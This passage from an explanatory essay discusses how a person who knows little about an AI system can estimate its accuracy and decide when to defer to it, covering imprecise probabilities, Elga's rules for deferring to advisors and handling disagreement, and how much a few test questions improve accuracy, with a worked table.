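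Treating either choice as reasonable causes trouble when there are several choices to make. Suppose a person can bet that the AI's next answer is right, winning $15 if it is and losing $10 if it isn't, and can bet that it is wrong on the same terms. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 profit. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them, because the first is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%. But the first bet looks bad at 35% and the second looks bad at 80%, so someone with the whole range could turn down both, one after the other, and miss a certain gain. Elga has used sequences of choices to argue that probabilities should be sharp. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument falls short.

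A second difficulty is that a person with a set of probabilities sometimes can't learn from evidence, as Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, suppose the set contains every prior from 35% to 80%, at every strength, and the AI then answers 20 test questions correctly. A prior of 35% with a strength of 1,000 rises only to 36%, and stronger ones rise even less, so the bottom of the range stays at 35%. If the person excludes strengths above 10, the same 20 answers raise the bottom of the range to 78%, but someone who knows nothing about the AI has no evidence for excluding them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for those who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence, because the ways to make learning possible seem to bring in assumptions the evidence doesn't support.

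### Elga on deferring to advisors

Elga divides the problem of using advice into two questions: how good the advisor is, and what to do with its opinion given that rating. He doesn't answer the first, which he considers as broad and as dependent on the subject as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis. His answer to the second shows what an uninformed person needs to estimate.

Complete deference comes in two forms. A person treats an advisor as an expert if, on learning that the advisor gives rain a 60% chance, they do the same. They treat the advisor as a guru if they adopt the probability the advisor would give after learning everything the person knows. Someone who has secretly seeded the clouds shouldn't adopt the 5% chance of rain given by a forecaster who doesn't know about the seeding, but the forecaster's judgment may still be excellent. A chatbot's user can often type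 in the missing information. Elga thinks either form of complete deference is rarely reasonable, since nobody should follow a forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants.

Elga's rule for ordinary advisors is that after a disagreement, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand, on the supposition that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. "Beforehand" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise you could discount the advisor simply for disagreeing with you.

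Elga defends the rule with an example about horse races. Two friends start out thinking they are equally good at judging which horse won. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, that friend will believe they were right in about 14 and conclude that they are the better judge, although neither friend has ever learned who won. Elga considers this conclusion absurd, and it would be just as absurd if the other friend were an AI.

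A disagreement is still evidence that at least one party is less reliable than expected, though it doesn't show which. Suppose each party has an even chance of being someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is right 50% of the time. One disagreement on a yes-or-no question then lowers the expected accuracy of both from 70% to 66%.

When two people seem equally reliable, the circumstances of their disagreement can still give one of them reason to favour their own answer. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that if the other's answer looked absurd, it was probably wrong, so they can now favour their own. A user can do the same when an AI's answer looks absurd, in subjects where the user can reliably tell what is absurd. In advanced mathematics, a strong model's answer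 may look absurd only because the user doesn't understand it.

An AI can also have opinions on how far people should follow AI. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argued that a policy of always moving toward the views of trusted advisors becomes incoherent when the dispute is about the policy itself. He recommended moving toward their views on many matters, but not on that policy.

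### What a few test questions are worth

None of these approaches gives an uninformed person a reliable estimate of an AI's accuracy, so it matters how easily they can correct their initial estimate. Suppose someone answers 65% of a certain kind of question correctly and expects an AI to answer 60% correctly. Without testing the AI, they would keep their own answers. Instead, they try it on a few questions whose answers they know, and defer to it from then on if their updated expectation is above 65%. The table shows how often they can expect to be right after the test, given their prior.

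| Prior strength | Standard deviation among similar systems | No test | 1 test question | 5 test questions | 20 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | 65.0% | 70.0% | 72.9% | 74.0% |
| 10 | 15 points | 65.0% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 100 | 5 points | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

All three people expect the AI to be right 60% of the time, and without a test all three do the same thing. For the person with a prior strength of 2, asking five test questions adds about eight right answers per hundred later questions, because the AI could easily turn out to be excellent. For the person with a strength of 100, the same test adds nothing, because even five right answers would raise the expectation only to 62%. That person would need to see 15 right answers in a row before deferring to the AI.

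Holding a prior too firmly therefore lowers a person's accuracy, which can't be seen from the prior's average alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person with a strength of 10 will typically start deferring after about three test questions, and the one with a strength of 100 after a little over 20. Until then, each is 25 percentage points less accurate than they would be if they deferred. A strength of 100 is justified if similar systems cluster within a few points of 60%. Someone who knows nothing about an AI seldom has grounds to think so, and should hold their prior loosely whatever its average.

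A short test detects large differences in accuracy much better than small ones. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 92% chance of answering at least four of five questions correctly, while one that is right 40% of the time has only a 9% chance. A score that high therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better system by more than ten. Between an 80% system and a 70% system, it multiplies the odds by only 1.4. But choosing the 70% system over the 80% one lowers accuracy by only ten percentage points, whereas choosing the 40% system over the 90% one lowers it by fifty.

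The test questions also have to resemble the ones the person will ask later. A lawyer can test a chatbot on leases they have already analysed, but a tenant who tests it on capital cities will learn little about how well it reads a lease.
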